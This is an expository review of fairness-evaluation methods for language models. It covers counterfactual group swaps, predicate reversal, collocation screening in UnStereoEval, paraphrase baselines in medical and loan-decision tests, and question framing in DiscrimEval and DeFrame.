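The researchers first checked how StereoSet scores change when the group named in a sentence changes. They rewrote 250 gender items by hand, so "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" became "Boys tend to be more soft than girls". For nationality and profession, they replaced the original group with ten others chosen at random. If the scores measured stereotypes, RoBERTa should have preferred the stereotyped word for the original group but not for the others.

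RoBERTa tended to prefer the stereotyped word in both the original and the rewritten items (71% and 64% of them for gender). The scores for individual items were almost the same, with correlations of 0.95 for gender, 0.92 for nationality and 0.88 for profession. In 39% of the gender items that StereoSet would count as stereotyped, RoBERTa preferred the stereotyped word even more strongly for the other gender. Word frequency explained part of this. The more common the stereotyped word was in books compared with its alternative, the more RoBERTa tended to prefer it (correlation of 0.41 for gender).

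For CrowS-Pairs, which already swaps the group, the researchers reversed the predicate instead. They changed "Women don't know how to drive" and its counterpart about men to say that each group knows how to drive. A model that preferred the original sentence about women because of the stereotype should no longer have preferred the sentence about women. RoBERTa's average preference for the sentence about the disadvantaged group barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.28, and the correlation between the original and negated pairs was 0.87.

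Models of this size have trouble with "not", which partly explains that result and may also have affected Selvam and colleagues' results. The researchers therefore made another 65 sets in which they changed a meaningful word, for example from "drive" to "cook". The average preference fell from 0.26 to 0.03, but the correlation was still 0.76. With so few sets, the estimates were too uncertain to show that the average had really changed.

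The new score combines both comparisons, and it still found bias in RoBERTa:

| Test set | Average f | Margin of error (95%) | Agrees with StereoSet score | Agrees with CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.18 | ±0.065 | 56% | 59% |
| Nationality | 0.095 | ±0.013 | 54% | 58% |
| Profession | 0.25 | ±0.017 | 62% | 64% |

For gender, an average of 0.18 means that the model's preference for the stereotyped word was about 20% stronger for the stereotyped group, so the confounds in the old scores do not explain all of the bias. The last two columns show how often an old score and f pointed in the same direction on an individual item, where chance is 50%. The old scores could support the right general conclusion about RoBERTa but were nearly useless for identifying which stereotypes it had learned.

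The margins of error for nationality and profession are too narrow because the researchers treated each of the ten replacements as a separate item, although all ten share the same sentence and word pair. The gender result does not have this problem. In a separate set of 142 Slovak items about competence, tested with a Slovak model, the average was 0.035 ± 0.04, so it could be zero.

### Limits of the design

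Reversing the predicate leaves some problems with wording. The researchers noticed that changing the present tense to the past often flipped the results for Slovak sentences about what women and men "don't know how to" do. Each item also compares only two words, and another pair with similar meanings might give a different answer. The four-sentence test therefore needs many predicates and several wordings of each.

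A suitable opposite can be hard to find. "Men can't drive" and "Men can't cook" are both natural sentences, but cooking has its own gender stereotype. The interaction then measures the difference between two stereotypes, and a high score could come from either. Some reversals also produce sentences that nobody would write, which brings back the problem of unusual phrasing.

The interaction is also the wrong measure for some questions. Suppose a sentiment system rates "The conversation with that boy was irritating" at 2.0 and the same sentence with "girl" at 1.5. With "delightful", the ratings are 4.5 for "boy" and 4.0 for "girl". The interaction is zero because the "girl" sentence scores half a point lower both times, but that half-point difference may be what the tester is looking for. In a test of scores or decisions, the reversed predicate is still useful because it shows whether the group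 difference persists or changes direction, but the tester should report the average difference alongside the interaction.

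## Collocation: sentences screened for words tied to one group

A model can assign a higher probability to a sentence with "she" than to the same sentence with "he", or the reverse, just because other words in the sentence often appear near that pronoun in training text. If "vacations" occurs unusually often near "she", the model may assign a higher probability to "She plans adventurous vacations every year" than to the version with "he". A tester has to remove such words to find out whether the model also favours one gender for other reasons.

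Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) built the UnStereoEval test for this purpose in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*. They expected models to give both versions of a sentence about the same probability if the sentence contained no words strongly tied to either pronoun.

### How UnStereoEval screens a sentence

The researchers scored each word by subtracting its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "he" from its PMI with "she":

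δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

The word counts come from ten-word windows in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Each word's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its rate near "she" to its rate near "he", as in Valentini and colleagues' work on word vectors. A positive score means the word is more closely tied to "she".

A sentence's score is its word score furthest from zero. The table shows this calculation for one sentence, using invented rates and natural logarithms.

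| Word | Uses per million near "she" | Uses per million near "he" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| plans | 300 | 330 | −0.10 |
| adventurous | 12 | 10 | 0.18 |
| vacations | 24 | 15 | 0.47 |
| every | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.00 |
| year | 2,000 | 2,100 | −0.05 |

The sentence takes the score of its most gendered word, "vacations", which is 0.47. Belem and colleagues used cut-offs of 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5, and this sentence passes all three. If "vacations" occurred 30 times per million near "she", the sentence would score 0.69 and pass only the 0.8 cut-off.

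The researchers then compared the probabilities a model gave the two versions. They counted a pair as neutral if neither version was more than 1.65 times as likely as the other. At that limit, a model generating one of the two versions would produce the more likely one 62% of the time.

Most existing test sentences contain strongly gendered words, so the researchers also generated new ones:

1. They drew 500 words at random from those with scores between −0.263 and 0.263, a range that includes "time" and "work" as well as rarities such as "disarrange".
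2. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for five sentences containing each word and "she", and five containing the word and "he". The prompt asked for gender-neutral sentences without stereotypes, with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 words.
3. They changed the pronouns to make the other version of each sentence.
4. They asked ChatGPT whether each version was likely or unlikely, and dropped the pair if either was unlikely.
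5. They removed sentences whose score exceeded the cut-off.

Six computer scientists checked 100 sentences from each of the three generated sets and on average judged 97% of them neutral.

### What the models preferred

Belem and colleagues tested 28 models, from GPT-J-6B (2021) to OLMo (2024), on the three generated sets. They also used Winogender and WinoBias, a similar set of sentences about occupations. The table gives the results with the 0.65 cut-off. A model favours the female version if it clearly preferred that version in more pairs than it clearly preferred the male one.

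| Test set | Pairs before screening | Pairs after | Neutral pairs, lowest to highest model | Models favouring the female version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-word limit | 4,404 | about 3,700 | 9% to 41% | 11 of 28 |
| 10-word limit | 4,740 | 3,401 | 14% to 36% | 12 of 28 |
| 20-word limit | 4,839 | 2,828 | 15% to 34% | 15 of 28 |
| WinoBias | 1,586 | 409 | 5% to 31% | 0 of 28 |
| Winogender | 240 | 107 | 3% to 44% | 0 of 28 |

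The paper's headline range of 9% to 41% matches the results for the shortest generated sentences, but some results for the two older sets fall outside it. Larger models were not consistently more neutral, and removing duplicate documents from the training text had no consistent effect.

Tightening the screen to 0.65 changed the share of neutral pairs in the shortest set by at most 1.33 percentage points. Belem and colleagues conclude that gendered words are not the only source of bias. But the generated sentences contained few gendered words even before screening, because the researchers had chosen neutral starting words and asked ChatGPT to avoid stereotypes. About 84% of the shortest sentences passed the screen, so the full and screened sets were mostly the same.

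Winogender is a better test of the screen because its occupations have stronger gender ties. Screening raised the share of neutral pairs in 23 of the 28 models, by an average of 5 points across all 28. That figure compares the pairs that passed with the full set, which includes them, so it understates how much they differ from the pairs the screen removed. The pairs that passed were neutral about 9 points more often than the removed pairs. Gendered words therefore seem to matter, although most of the preference remains without them.

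### The head start of "he"

The researchers expected equal probabilities without accounting for how common each pronoun is. The probability of each version includes the probability of its pronoun, and screening out gendered words doesn't change that. The same problem arose with the names "John" and "Mary". In the Wikipedia text that Valentini and colleagues used, "he" was about 3.4 times as common as "she". A model that reproduced those frequencies exactly would give the male version of every sentence about 3.4 times the probability of the female version, even if no other word was tied to either gender. Under the 1.65 rule, it would score 0% neutral.

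This explanation fits the older test sets well. All 28 models favoured the male version in both sets, and screening strengthened that preference in every model on WinoBias. For Llama-2-70B, the share of pairs that clearly favoured the male version exceeded the share that clearly favoured the female version by 56 points before screening and 69 points after. The preference probably grew because the screen removed occupations such as "nurse" that had made "she" more likely in some sentences, so a larger share of the remaining sentences defaulted to "he".

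Many models favoured the female version of the generated sentences. In the shortest set, Pythia-1.4B favoured the male version by 61 points, while Pythia-2.8B, trained on the same text, favoured the female version by 52. Another 1.4B model, trained on that text with duplicate documents removed, favoured the female version by 56. Neither the frequency of "he" in the training text nor collocation can by itself explain these reversals.

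The position of the pronoun may affect these results. It is usually the first word in the two shorter sets, so a left-to-right model has no earlier words from the sentence to use in predicting it. In WinoBias and Winogender it typically comes after eight or nine other words, including an occupation. A model's tendency to begin texts with one pronoun rather than the other could therefore shift most of the short pairs in the same direction. But a uniform shift can't explain all of the results, because each model's preference also varied from sentence to sentence. MPT-30B clearly preferred the female version in about 73% of the shortest pairs and the male version in about 18%.

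Scoring only the shared words, as the CrowS-Pairs formula does, would remove both the higher baseline probability of "he" and any irregularity in the model's probabilities at the start of a text. Each pair could instead be compared with the model's average preference across the set. If "he" is usually three times as likely, a sentence in which it is ten times as likely is still well above the average.

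Even so, the default preference can itself be harmful. In *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (AIhub, 2024), written for general readers, Belem gives the example of a sentence expressing appreciation that somebody is here. A model that usually wrote it with "he" and seldom with "she" might imply that people value men's company more.

### What single-word scores miss

A sentence can also pass the screen while its words together favour one gender. In the example about vacations, each word falls within the strictest cut-off. But if the words acted independently, their combined effect would be the product of their individual ratios:

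(300/330) × (12/10) × (24/15) × (1,000/1,000) × (2,000/2,100) ≈ 1.66

The associations alone would make the "she" version 1.66 times as likely, just enough to count as a preference. A sentence with three words that each scored 0.4 would also pass the screen, although together they would favour "she" by 3.3 to 1. More of these small associations can add up in longer sentences. Adding up the word scores would catch these cases, but would still miss words that acquire a gender association only in combination. For example, "is expecting in May" suggests pregnancy more strongly than any of its words does alone.

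The screen also leaves many words unscored, because a word gets a score only if it occurs near both "he" and "she" at least once in the Pile's counts. About 46% of the English words the researchers considered met this condition. "Brad is known for [his/her] creativity" passed the 0.5 cut-off, and only ChatGPT's check for unlikely sentences removed it. The scores are also based only on "he" and "she", while many test sentences use "him", "his" or "her".

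Belem and colleagues looked for patterns in the sentences where most models preferred the same version, but found no obvious ones. Some of their examples resemble familiar stereotypes. In the 20-word set, most models preferred "she" for a person who unwinds with loved ones and "he" for a person who dodges a swerving car. Other preferences are hard to explain that way, such as "she" for painting a perfect square. These are a few selected examples, so they cannot show how often word combinations caused a preference.

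### Is the 1.65 rule too strict?

The rule applies to the probability of the whole sentence, so small differences can add up. If five words are each 11% more likely after "she" than after "he", the female version is 1.69 times as likely and the pair is no longer neutral. In a sentence with 20 such words, a 2.6% difference per word would be enough.

The researchers also repeated the calculation with looser limits. The size of a model's typical preference can be calculated from the area under the resulting curve. After screening at 0.65, the more likely version in the shortest set was typically about 2.2 times as likely as the other for GPT-J-6B and 72 times as likely for MPT-30B. These figures assume natural logarithms, but the paper describes its scale as base 10, which would make both ratios much larger.

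Based on the lower estimates, a somewhat looser rule would make GPT-J-6B look much more neutral, but MPT-30B only slightly more. The strict limit therefore partly explains some models' low scores, but not the overall result.

Without a baseline from a harmless swap, it is also unclear how neutral a model should be. A tester could get one by replacing one man's name with another that is equally common and has the same number of tokens. If most of those pairs also differed by more than 1.65 to 1, a score of 40% neutral for "he" and "she" would be unremarkable. The case for a gender effect would be much stronger if nearly all of the name pairs were neutral.

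UnStereoEval shows that models still strongly prefer one version of a sentence over the other after individually gendered words are screened out. The evidence doesn't establish that these preferences come from beliefs about men and women, or that they are unrelated to the training text.

### Keeping only swaps that fit the sentence

UnStereoEval discards sentences with strongly gendered words. A tester can instead keep the sentence and discard group terms that do not fit it. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did this when they trained hate speech classifiers, keeping only substitutes for which GPT-2 gave the new sentence at least as high a probability as the original.

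The researchers checked what this filter removes by applying it to about two million posts from Gab, a social network, trying 77 group terms in each. In 2.9% of the posts, the original group term produced the most probable sentence, so the filter generally left no alternatives to compare with it. The researchers took 500 of these posts, blanked out the group term and had three annotators pick the missing term from four options. The annotators were right 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Many of the posts therefore contained language specific to the group they targeted.

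Selecting which swaps to use in training reduced the average gap between swapped versions of neutral template sentences. The gap fell from 1.99 to 0.87 for a classifier trained on one collection of posts and from 1.16 to 0.53 for one trained on another. Using every swap in non-hateful posts, as Garg and colleagues had done, gave gaps of 1.98 and 0.98. But replacing group terms with random words during training also reduced the first gap, to 1.24, so not all of that improvement came from finding suitable groups.

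The rule limits how much less likely the new sentence can be than the original, but not how much more likely, so it does not match the two on probability. If GPT-2 assigns a sentence twice the probability with "Christians" as with "Muslims", the filter accepts a change from "Muslims" to "Christians" but rejects the reverse. It would accept the first change even if the new sentence were a thousand times as likely. A tester who wanted matched pairs would need to limit the difference in both directions.

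Even then, the filter would be unsuitable for some tests. GPT-2 has stereotypes, which the researchers used to identify hate speech aimed at particular groups. In a bias test, the same filter would tend to remove sentences in which a stereotype makes one group much more likely than another, and these may be the sentences the tester most needs. If the model under test also did the filtering, comparing sentence probabilities would be circular, because the filter would have kept only the pairs that the model rates as about equally likely. Matching is more useful when the tested output is a separate decision or score, and when a different model judges the sentences.

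### Rewriting the text with a language model

Some texts refer to a group in several places, so substituting a single word does not work. Fryer and colleagues give the example of a comment about headscarves that also mentions Muslim women. Their language model changed the headscarves to yarmulkes and the women to Jewish men, which kept the comment coherent.

The researchers gave LaMDA, a Google chat model from 2022, instructions such as "make this not about Muslims", and it produced up to 16 versions of each comment. Software discarded versions that differed too much from the original or still seemed to mention the group, and three of the researchers rated the best remaining version. A good version had to read fluently, contain no reference to the group, deserve the same toxicity label and stay reasonably close to the original meaning.

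They compared this with three other methods on 200 harmless comments that mentioned Islam.

| Method | Good versions |
|---|---|
| Replacing words from a list with Christian equivalents | 84.5% |
| Rewriting with LaMDA | 62.3% |
| Deleting words on the list | 33.0% |
| Rewriting with Polyjuice, an earlier program | 10.5% |

The word list did best, partly because many Islamic terms have an obvious Christian equivalent. For comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people, the list and LaMDA had nearly equal success rates, between 35% and 51%, although the researchers tried the list on only 20 comments per topic. Of the 200 comments for which LaMDA's top-ranked version failed, 105 had a plausible lower-ranked version.

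Fryer and colleagues then ran the good versions through Perspective, a public toxicity classifier. Compared with the originals about Islam, the average score fell by 0.08 with the word list, 0.15 with LaMDA and 0.17 with deletion. They suggest that the classifier may treat all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic, so changing one religion to another would hide part of the problem. This resembles the effect of race labels on Gopher, where both "White" and "Black" lowered the score. However, each method succeeded with a different selection of comments, which could also explain some of the gap.

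Rewriting a sentence gives less precise control than swapping one word. LaMDA changed "Some people are born transgender" to "Some people are born left-handed", which is fluent and harmless but compares gender identity with an unrelated trait. In another comment, it replaced the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar with the Democrats, the Republicans and the Supreme Court. If the toxicity score changes, the tester can't tell whether religion, foreign countries or American politics caused the change. The method also needs human reviewers, and the researchers used it only to remove references to a group, to avoid generating new text about minorities.

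### Checking swapped sentences for grammar and truth

Automatic checks are a compromise between a plain swap and a free rewrite. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) developed such checks in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* to balance the groups mentioned in training data, but testers could also use them to screen sentence pairs.

The program skips sentences that appear to describe politics or history, because changing a group there can make a true statement false. A language model chooses the replacement word in 80% of cases, and the program picks one at random from a list in the rest. A language model then checks the new sentence for grammar and factual correctness. One person reviewed 100 results for each method and attribute.

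| Attribute | Correct decisions, plain swap | Correct decisions, with checks | Sentences changed, plain swap | Sentences changed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 190,000 | 80,000 |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 18,000 | 1,300 |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 6,100 | 1,200 |

A decision counted as correct if it was either a good swap or a justified refusal to change the sentence. The program changed only about 2% of the sentences that mentioned age, so the 78% for age is not the share of new sentences that were good. For religion, even the checked version was wrong more often than right.

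Görge and colleagues explain that gender is easier to swap than age or religion because English pronouns reveal it even when it is irrelevant. In "The engineer said she would review the code", for example, changing "she" to "he" leaves a natural sentence. Writers seldom mention age or religion unless it matters to the topic, so swapping those terms is more likely to make the rest of the text odd or false.

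The checks therefore produce more believable pairs by favouring sentences in which the group is incidental. Such sentences may suit a hiring test, but someone testing how a model handles comments about religion would lose much of the relevant text. Reporting how many sentences the checks rejected, and for which groups, would show how much of the original material remains.

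## Narrative framing: swaps in case histories, biographies and applications

A case history or job application can run to several hundred words, and a gender swap changes only a few of them. The rest of the document contains most of what the model needs for its decision, and the document's tone, level of detail and closing question can all affect the answer. If the answer changes after a swap, the tester needs to know whether some other small edit would have changed it just as easily.

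### Swapping the gender or rewording a sentence

Yang and colleagues made this comparison with 919 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. They left out any question in which gender mattered to the diagnosis, so the right answer was the same for a man and a woman. They made two edited versions of each question, one with all the gendered terms swapped and one with a randomly chosen sentence paraphrased by GPT-5.2.

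A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answers on 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and on 14.1% after the paraphrase. The difference is about seven questions and could easily be due to chance. A tester who ran only the swap might have reported that the patient's gender affects one medical answer in seven.

The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, gave a different result. It changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). Gender therefore seems to have had some effect of its own on this model, but far less than the 7.4% suggests.

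The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the swap does. When Yang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B judge whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% altered 14%. Comparing a one-word swap with a complete rewrite could therefore hide a real effect of gender, and comparing a swap that changes many words with a one-word paraphrase could create a false one.

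The researchers therefore measured what share of the tokens each swap changed and gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that matched that share within half a percentage point. One patient's message, about arms that ache after a sneeze, had 58 tokens, and the gender swap changed one of them. The matching paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of how intense the ache was.

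The right baseline depends on the edit. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test that adds one phrase to a case, such as a note that the patient is uninsured or needs an interpreter, and compares the result with the original case. The natural baseline here is an added phrase of the same length with no social meaning, such as "Form: page 1 of 1".

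### Measuring the size of a change

A flip rate misses any change that leaves the answer the same, so Yang and colleagues also compared the probabilities behind the answers. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after an edit, and M is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ · Σ P(k) log₂ [P(k)/M(k)] + ½ · Σ Q(k) log₂ [Q(k)/M(k)]

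where both sums run over the possible answers k. The result is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if they don't overlap at all. When the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the JSD is 0.021 although the answer stays "yes". When it falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the answer flips but the JSD is only 0.007. A rise from 0.85 to 0.95 also gives 0.021, because the measure ignores direction.

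For each document, the researchers subtracted the paraphrase's JSD from the swap's, then tested whether the average difference was above zero. A flip rate is a single figure for the whole set, so they resampled the documents 1,000 times with replacement and counted how often the swap produced no more flips than the paraphrase. When they ran many tests, they used stricter significance thresholds because some would otherwise have passed by chance.

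### Gender and tone in messages from patients

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, June 2025) reported that language models react more than clinicians do to a patient's gender and style of writing. It used 100 texts about patients, half of them summaries of cancer cases with a question from the patient and half health questions from Reddit. A language model edited each text in four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant words such as "maybe", and adding colourful ones such as "wow" and "really". Four models and 36 medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource.

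The claim rests on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the edited one. It is the average pointwise mutual information over all pairs of answers:

MI = Σ P(a, b) · log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Higher mutual information is supposed to mean more stable decisions, and the medical students scored higher than the models on nearly every comparison. But mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that recommends tests for 99 of 100 patients and gives the same answers after the edit would score only 0.06. A student who recommends tests for 50 of the 100 and then changes 10 answers, five in each direction, would score 0.37 and so look much more stable than the model.

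This problem affects the MedPerturb results. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so their scores on those two questions would have been low even if no answer had changed. The comparison with the students is therefore weak evidence that the models were more sensitive.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 and added matched paraphrases. They ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. Only five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. That edit changed answers about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. None of the 60 tests involving gender was significant.

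Even the five positive results should be interpreted cautiously. The typical colourful edit changed more than half of the tokens, and the paraphrases often changed fewer. For the message about sneezing, the colourful edit made 222 changes and the closest paraphrase made 142. A smaller paraphrase makes the effect of colourful language look larger than it is, although Yang and colleagues think the mismatch was too small in most cases to explain the result. Colourful language can also change the medical content. A patient whose arm "really" hurts may be in more pain, so a model's advice against staying at home may be appropriate.

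The gender results don't have the matching problem, since 196 of the 200 paraphrases were within half a percentage point of their target. But the sample is small. With 100 texts, one extra changed answer is a percentage point, and a difference of two or three points would usually go unnoticed. The researchers checked that their method could find a very large effect by swapping the gender and asking "Is this patient male?" The models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, and every measure detected the effect, but this doesn't show that the method would have found a small one.

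### Randomness and rewording

Yang and colleagues also collected ten answers to each version and tested whether answers to the edited text differed from answers to the original by more than randomness would explain. The answers differed by this standard in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Two of the 14 were gender swaps on the larger model, for the questions about managing at home and about tests and other resources.

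Twelve of the 14, including both gender swaps, showed no significant effect when compared with a paraphrase. A tester who ruled out only randomness would therefore have concluded that gender or tone caused many changes that a harmless rewording might also have caused. However, the two checks used different statistics and the paraphrase check was more demanding, so some of the twelve may have failed it for that reason.

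### Small changes that all go one way

A model can still be biased even if swapping a token changes its output no more than a paraphrase does. The invented figures below show how four applicants' log-odds of getting a loan change after each kind of edit.

| Applicant | After a paraphrase | After a swap from man to woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| C | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.3 |
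| Average size of the change | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average with its sign | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Changing the applicant from a man to a woman always lowers the chance of getting the loan, while the paraphrase raises it as often as it lowers it. A test that ignores direction would miss this difference and show only that the paraphrase has the larger effect. An applicant with a 50% chance as a man would have a 43% chance as a woman, so a bank that processed thousands of applications would turn away many more women.

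In the emergency cases that Young and Matthews used, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed the urgency level in 12.0% of pairs when the researchers swapped the patient's gender and first name. It changed the level in 11.9% of pairs when they removed name, age and gender from both versions. The swap barely affected the flip rate, but it did affect the direction of the changes. After the swap, the woman got the less urgent level more than twice as often as the man did, while with the details removed the two directions were equally common. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where the woman got the less urgent level in 91 of 101 changed pairs.

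Removing those details should have left two identical texts, so the 11.9% looks like randomness in DeepSeek's answers. The 0.4% figure for repeated runs came from Gemini-3-Flash alone and evidently doesn't apply to every model. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer more often with the details removed (63.5% of pairs) than after the swap (43.8%), so its high flip rate is little evidence that it reacts to gender.

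### Loans, visas and job offers

The same issue affects the reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions on matters such as loans, visas and job offers. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) described a person in a paragraph and asked a yes-or-no question, with "yes" always the better outcome for that person. They varied age, gender and race to make 9,450 versions. Their discrimination score is the average difference in the log-odds of "yes" between a group and a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1.0 is equivalent to the chance of "yes" rising from 50% to 73%.

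Claude 2.0, from 2023, favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and it disadvantaged people over 60. The effects of race and of being non-binary were smaller when names replaced the explicit labels.

Tamkin and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the questions in six ways, for example as a bulleted list, with emotional language or with typing errors. They applied each rewrite to every group's version, as in the rewording experiments on single sentences. Emotional language made the differences between groups larger and a formal list made them smaller, but their direction stayed largely the same.

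Yang and colleagues ran DiscrimEval on the two Llama 3.1 models and compared 14 groups with the 60-year-old white man. The raw differences on the larger model were big, at +1.00 for Black people, +0.33 for women and −0.72 for 100-year-olds, but no group differed significantly from the paraphrase baseline on either model.

According to an appendix, these tests checked whether the demographic edit moved the answers further than the paraphrase did, in either direction. An average of +1.00 over 70 decisions means that the changes did not cancel out, but the researchers don't report the corresponding average for the paraphrases. If that average was close to zero, the models may well have consistently favoured Black people, and the test would have been poorly suited to detecting this. Yang and colleagues don't present the result as contradicting the one for Claude 2.0, since they used different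 models. The result shows that the edits were not unusually disruptive, but leaves open whether the models favoured one group.

### Professors and nurses

Yang and colleagues did run a directional test on a set of real biographies. They took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked two Qwen3 models from 2025 which of the two professions the person had. For each text, they recorded the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse". They then swapped all the gendered terms and fitted the equation

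Δ = β · d + ε

Here Δ is the log-odds for the swapped biography minus the log-odds for the paraphrased one, d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and ε is the residual. β is the average effect of making the person female.

Swapping in both directions cancels any effect shared by the edits. Suppose that the log-odds are 0.5 lower for female than for male, and that any swap also lowers them by 0.3. Swaps to female would then change the log-odds by −0.8 and swaps to male by +0.2. Half the difference between these changes is −0.5, the effect of gender alone.

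The estimate was −0.52 for the smaller model and −0.49 for the larger one, and neither is plausibly due to chance. Yet the swap changed the models' answers only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. A shift of 0.5 would lower an even chance of "professor" to 38%, but most biographies left little doubt about the profession, with log-odds typically 15 or more from zero. At log-odds of +15, the same shift raises the probability of "nurse" from about 3 to 5 in ten million.

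The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the models associate women with nursing, but almost no evidence of harm on this task. The same shift could matter in decisions with more borderline cases, such as whom to interview, but the biographies can't show whether it would occur there.

### Pain treatment and imperfect paraphrases

*Q-Pain* (2021) is a set of medical cases for testing whether a model withholds pain medication from some groups. One case, quoted in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (2024), describes a 52-year-old whose worsening back and leg pain has not responded to ordinary painkillers. The model must decide whether to offer hydrocodone, an opioid. The *Q-Pain* study found that GPT-2 (2019) was most likely to refuse Asian men.

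Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 50 cases, comparing eight groups in 28 pairs. Five pairs differed significantly in how likely GPT-2 was to refuse treatment, and in three of these the refusal rate was higher for Asian men. In four of the five, paraphrasing one group's text also had a significant effect. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent racial bias may be general sensitivity to wording.

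That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the test. Two effects can both be significant and still differ in size or direction, so the researchers would have needed to compare them directly. The result does show that the effects of paraphrasing don't always cancel out. Here they shifted the average probability of refusal, perhaps because GPT-5.2 tends to use a particular style. Paraphrasing both groups' texts in the same way, as in Tamkin and colleagues' rewrites, would largely remove such a shift from the comparison.

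A second analysis applied the equation used for the biographies to compare Black and Asian patients with White ones, on GPT-2 and the two Qwen3 models. The only significant result out of 12 was that GPT-2's outputs favored treatment less for Asian men than for White men when the baseline was an added sentence. This difference almost disappeared when the baseline was a matched paraphrase.

This analysis is less reliable than the one on biographies. Every comparison started from a White patient, so a shift caused by the paraphrase could not cancel out. For Black patients and the smaller Qwen3 model, the estimate was +0.23 or +0.54, depending on the baseline. The tests could also detect only worse treatment of Black and Asian patients. GPT-2's result for Black patients had a p-value of 0.999 against the paraphrase, so a test for better treatment would have been clearly significant with that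 baseline, though not with the added sentence.

Yang and colleagues report that *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* found no significant overall bias on these cases in eight models newer than GPT-2.

All these comparisons also assume that the paraphrase preserves the meaning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case can guarantee this, because a small change can make a symptom sound more serious or a patient less reliable. A paraphrase that changes the meaning should change some answers, which makes the baseline too high and a real effect of gender or race harder to detect.

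### Asking the opposite question

The wording of the final question can matter as much as the description of the person. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, varied both the question and the group. They started with the DiscrimEval decisions and had a language model write an opposite version of each, so that "no" became the favourable answer, as if a bank asked whether to refuse a loan instead of whether to grant it. They tested eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

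When "yes" was the favourable answer, all eight models slightly favoured women over men. When "no" was the favourable answer, four favoured women, three favoured men and one showed no difference. The table gives the discrimination scores for three cases. A positive score means that the model favoured the named group over men. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model and group | "Yes" is favourable | "No" is favourable | Average | Pull towards "yes" |
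|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, non-binary people | 0.244 | 0.299 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-3-12B, non-binary people | 0.215 | −0.247 | −0.02 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, women | 0.090 | −0.694 | −0.30 | 0.39 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that Gemma switched from favouring non-binary people to favouring men. A simpler explanation is that the word "non-binary" makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which would look like favouritism when "yes" grants the loan and like discrimination when "yes" refuses it. Half the difference between the two scores measures this tendency, and their average measures any remaining bias, which is close to zero for Gemma. Llama favoured non-binary people with either question, while Qwen was less favourable to women on average and also said "yes" to them more often.

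This is the same remedy as reversing the predicate in a single sentence, and it depends on the two questions being true opposites. DiscrimEval's original design, in which "yes" is always good for the person, can't separate favouritism from a tendency to agree. That limitation applies to the results for Claude 2.0 and to Yang and colleagues' reanalysis.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested framing, but in separate documents from the ones with demographic swaps. Changing a statement such as "95% of patients survived" to "5% of patients died" altered 5.0% of decisions on average, about as many as trivial edits did. The effect varied widely between fields. In finance, reframing changed 20.4% of decisions, and changing the source of the advice, such as from a bank's top analyst to an amateur's blog, changed 22.6%. A reader might reasonably trust the analyst more, so the second figure doesn't purely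 reflect error. Because each document varied only one thing, the experiment can't show whether negative framing makes a model treat groups less equally.

### Adding details to a hiring test

Longer and more realistic documents can also make a group difference appear. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide whether to interview applicants whose résumés differed in the name. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a short, general prompt, the gaps between groups were near zero, which agrees with Tamkin and colleagues' finding that such instructions work well.

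The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when given details about Meta, all chose Black applicants for interview more often than White ones, by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Every difference favoured Black applicants over White ones or women over men.

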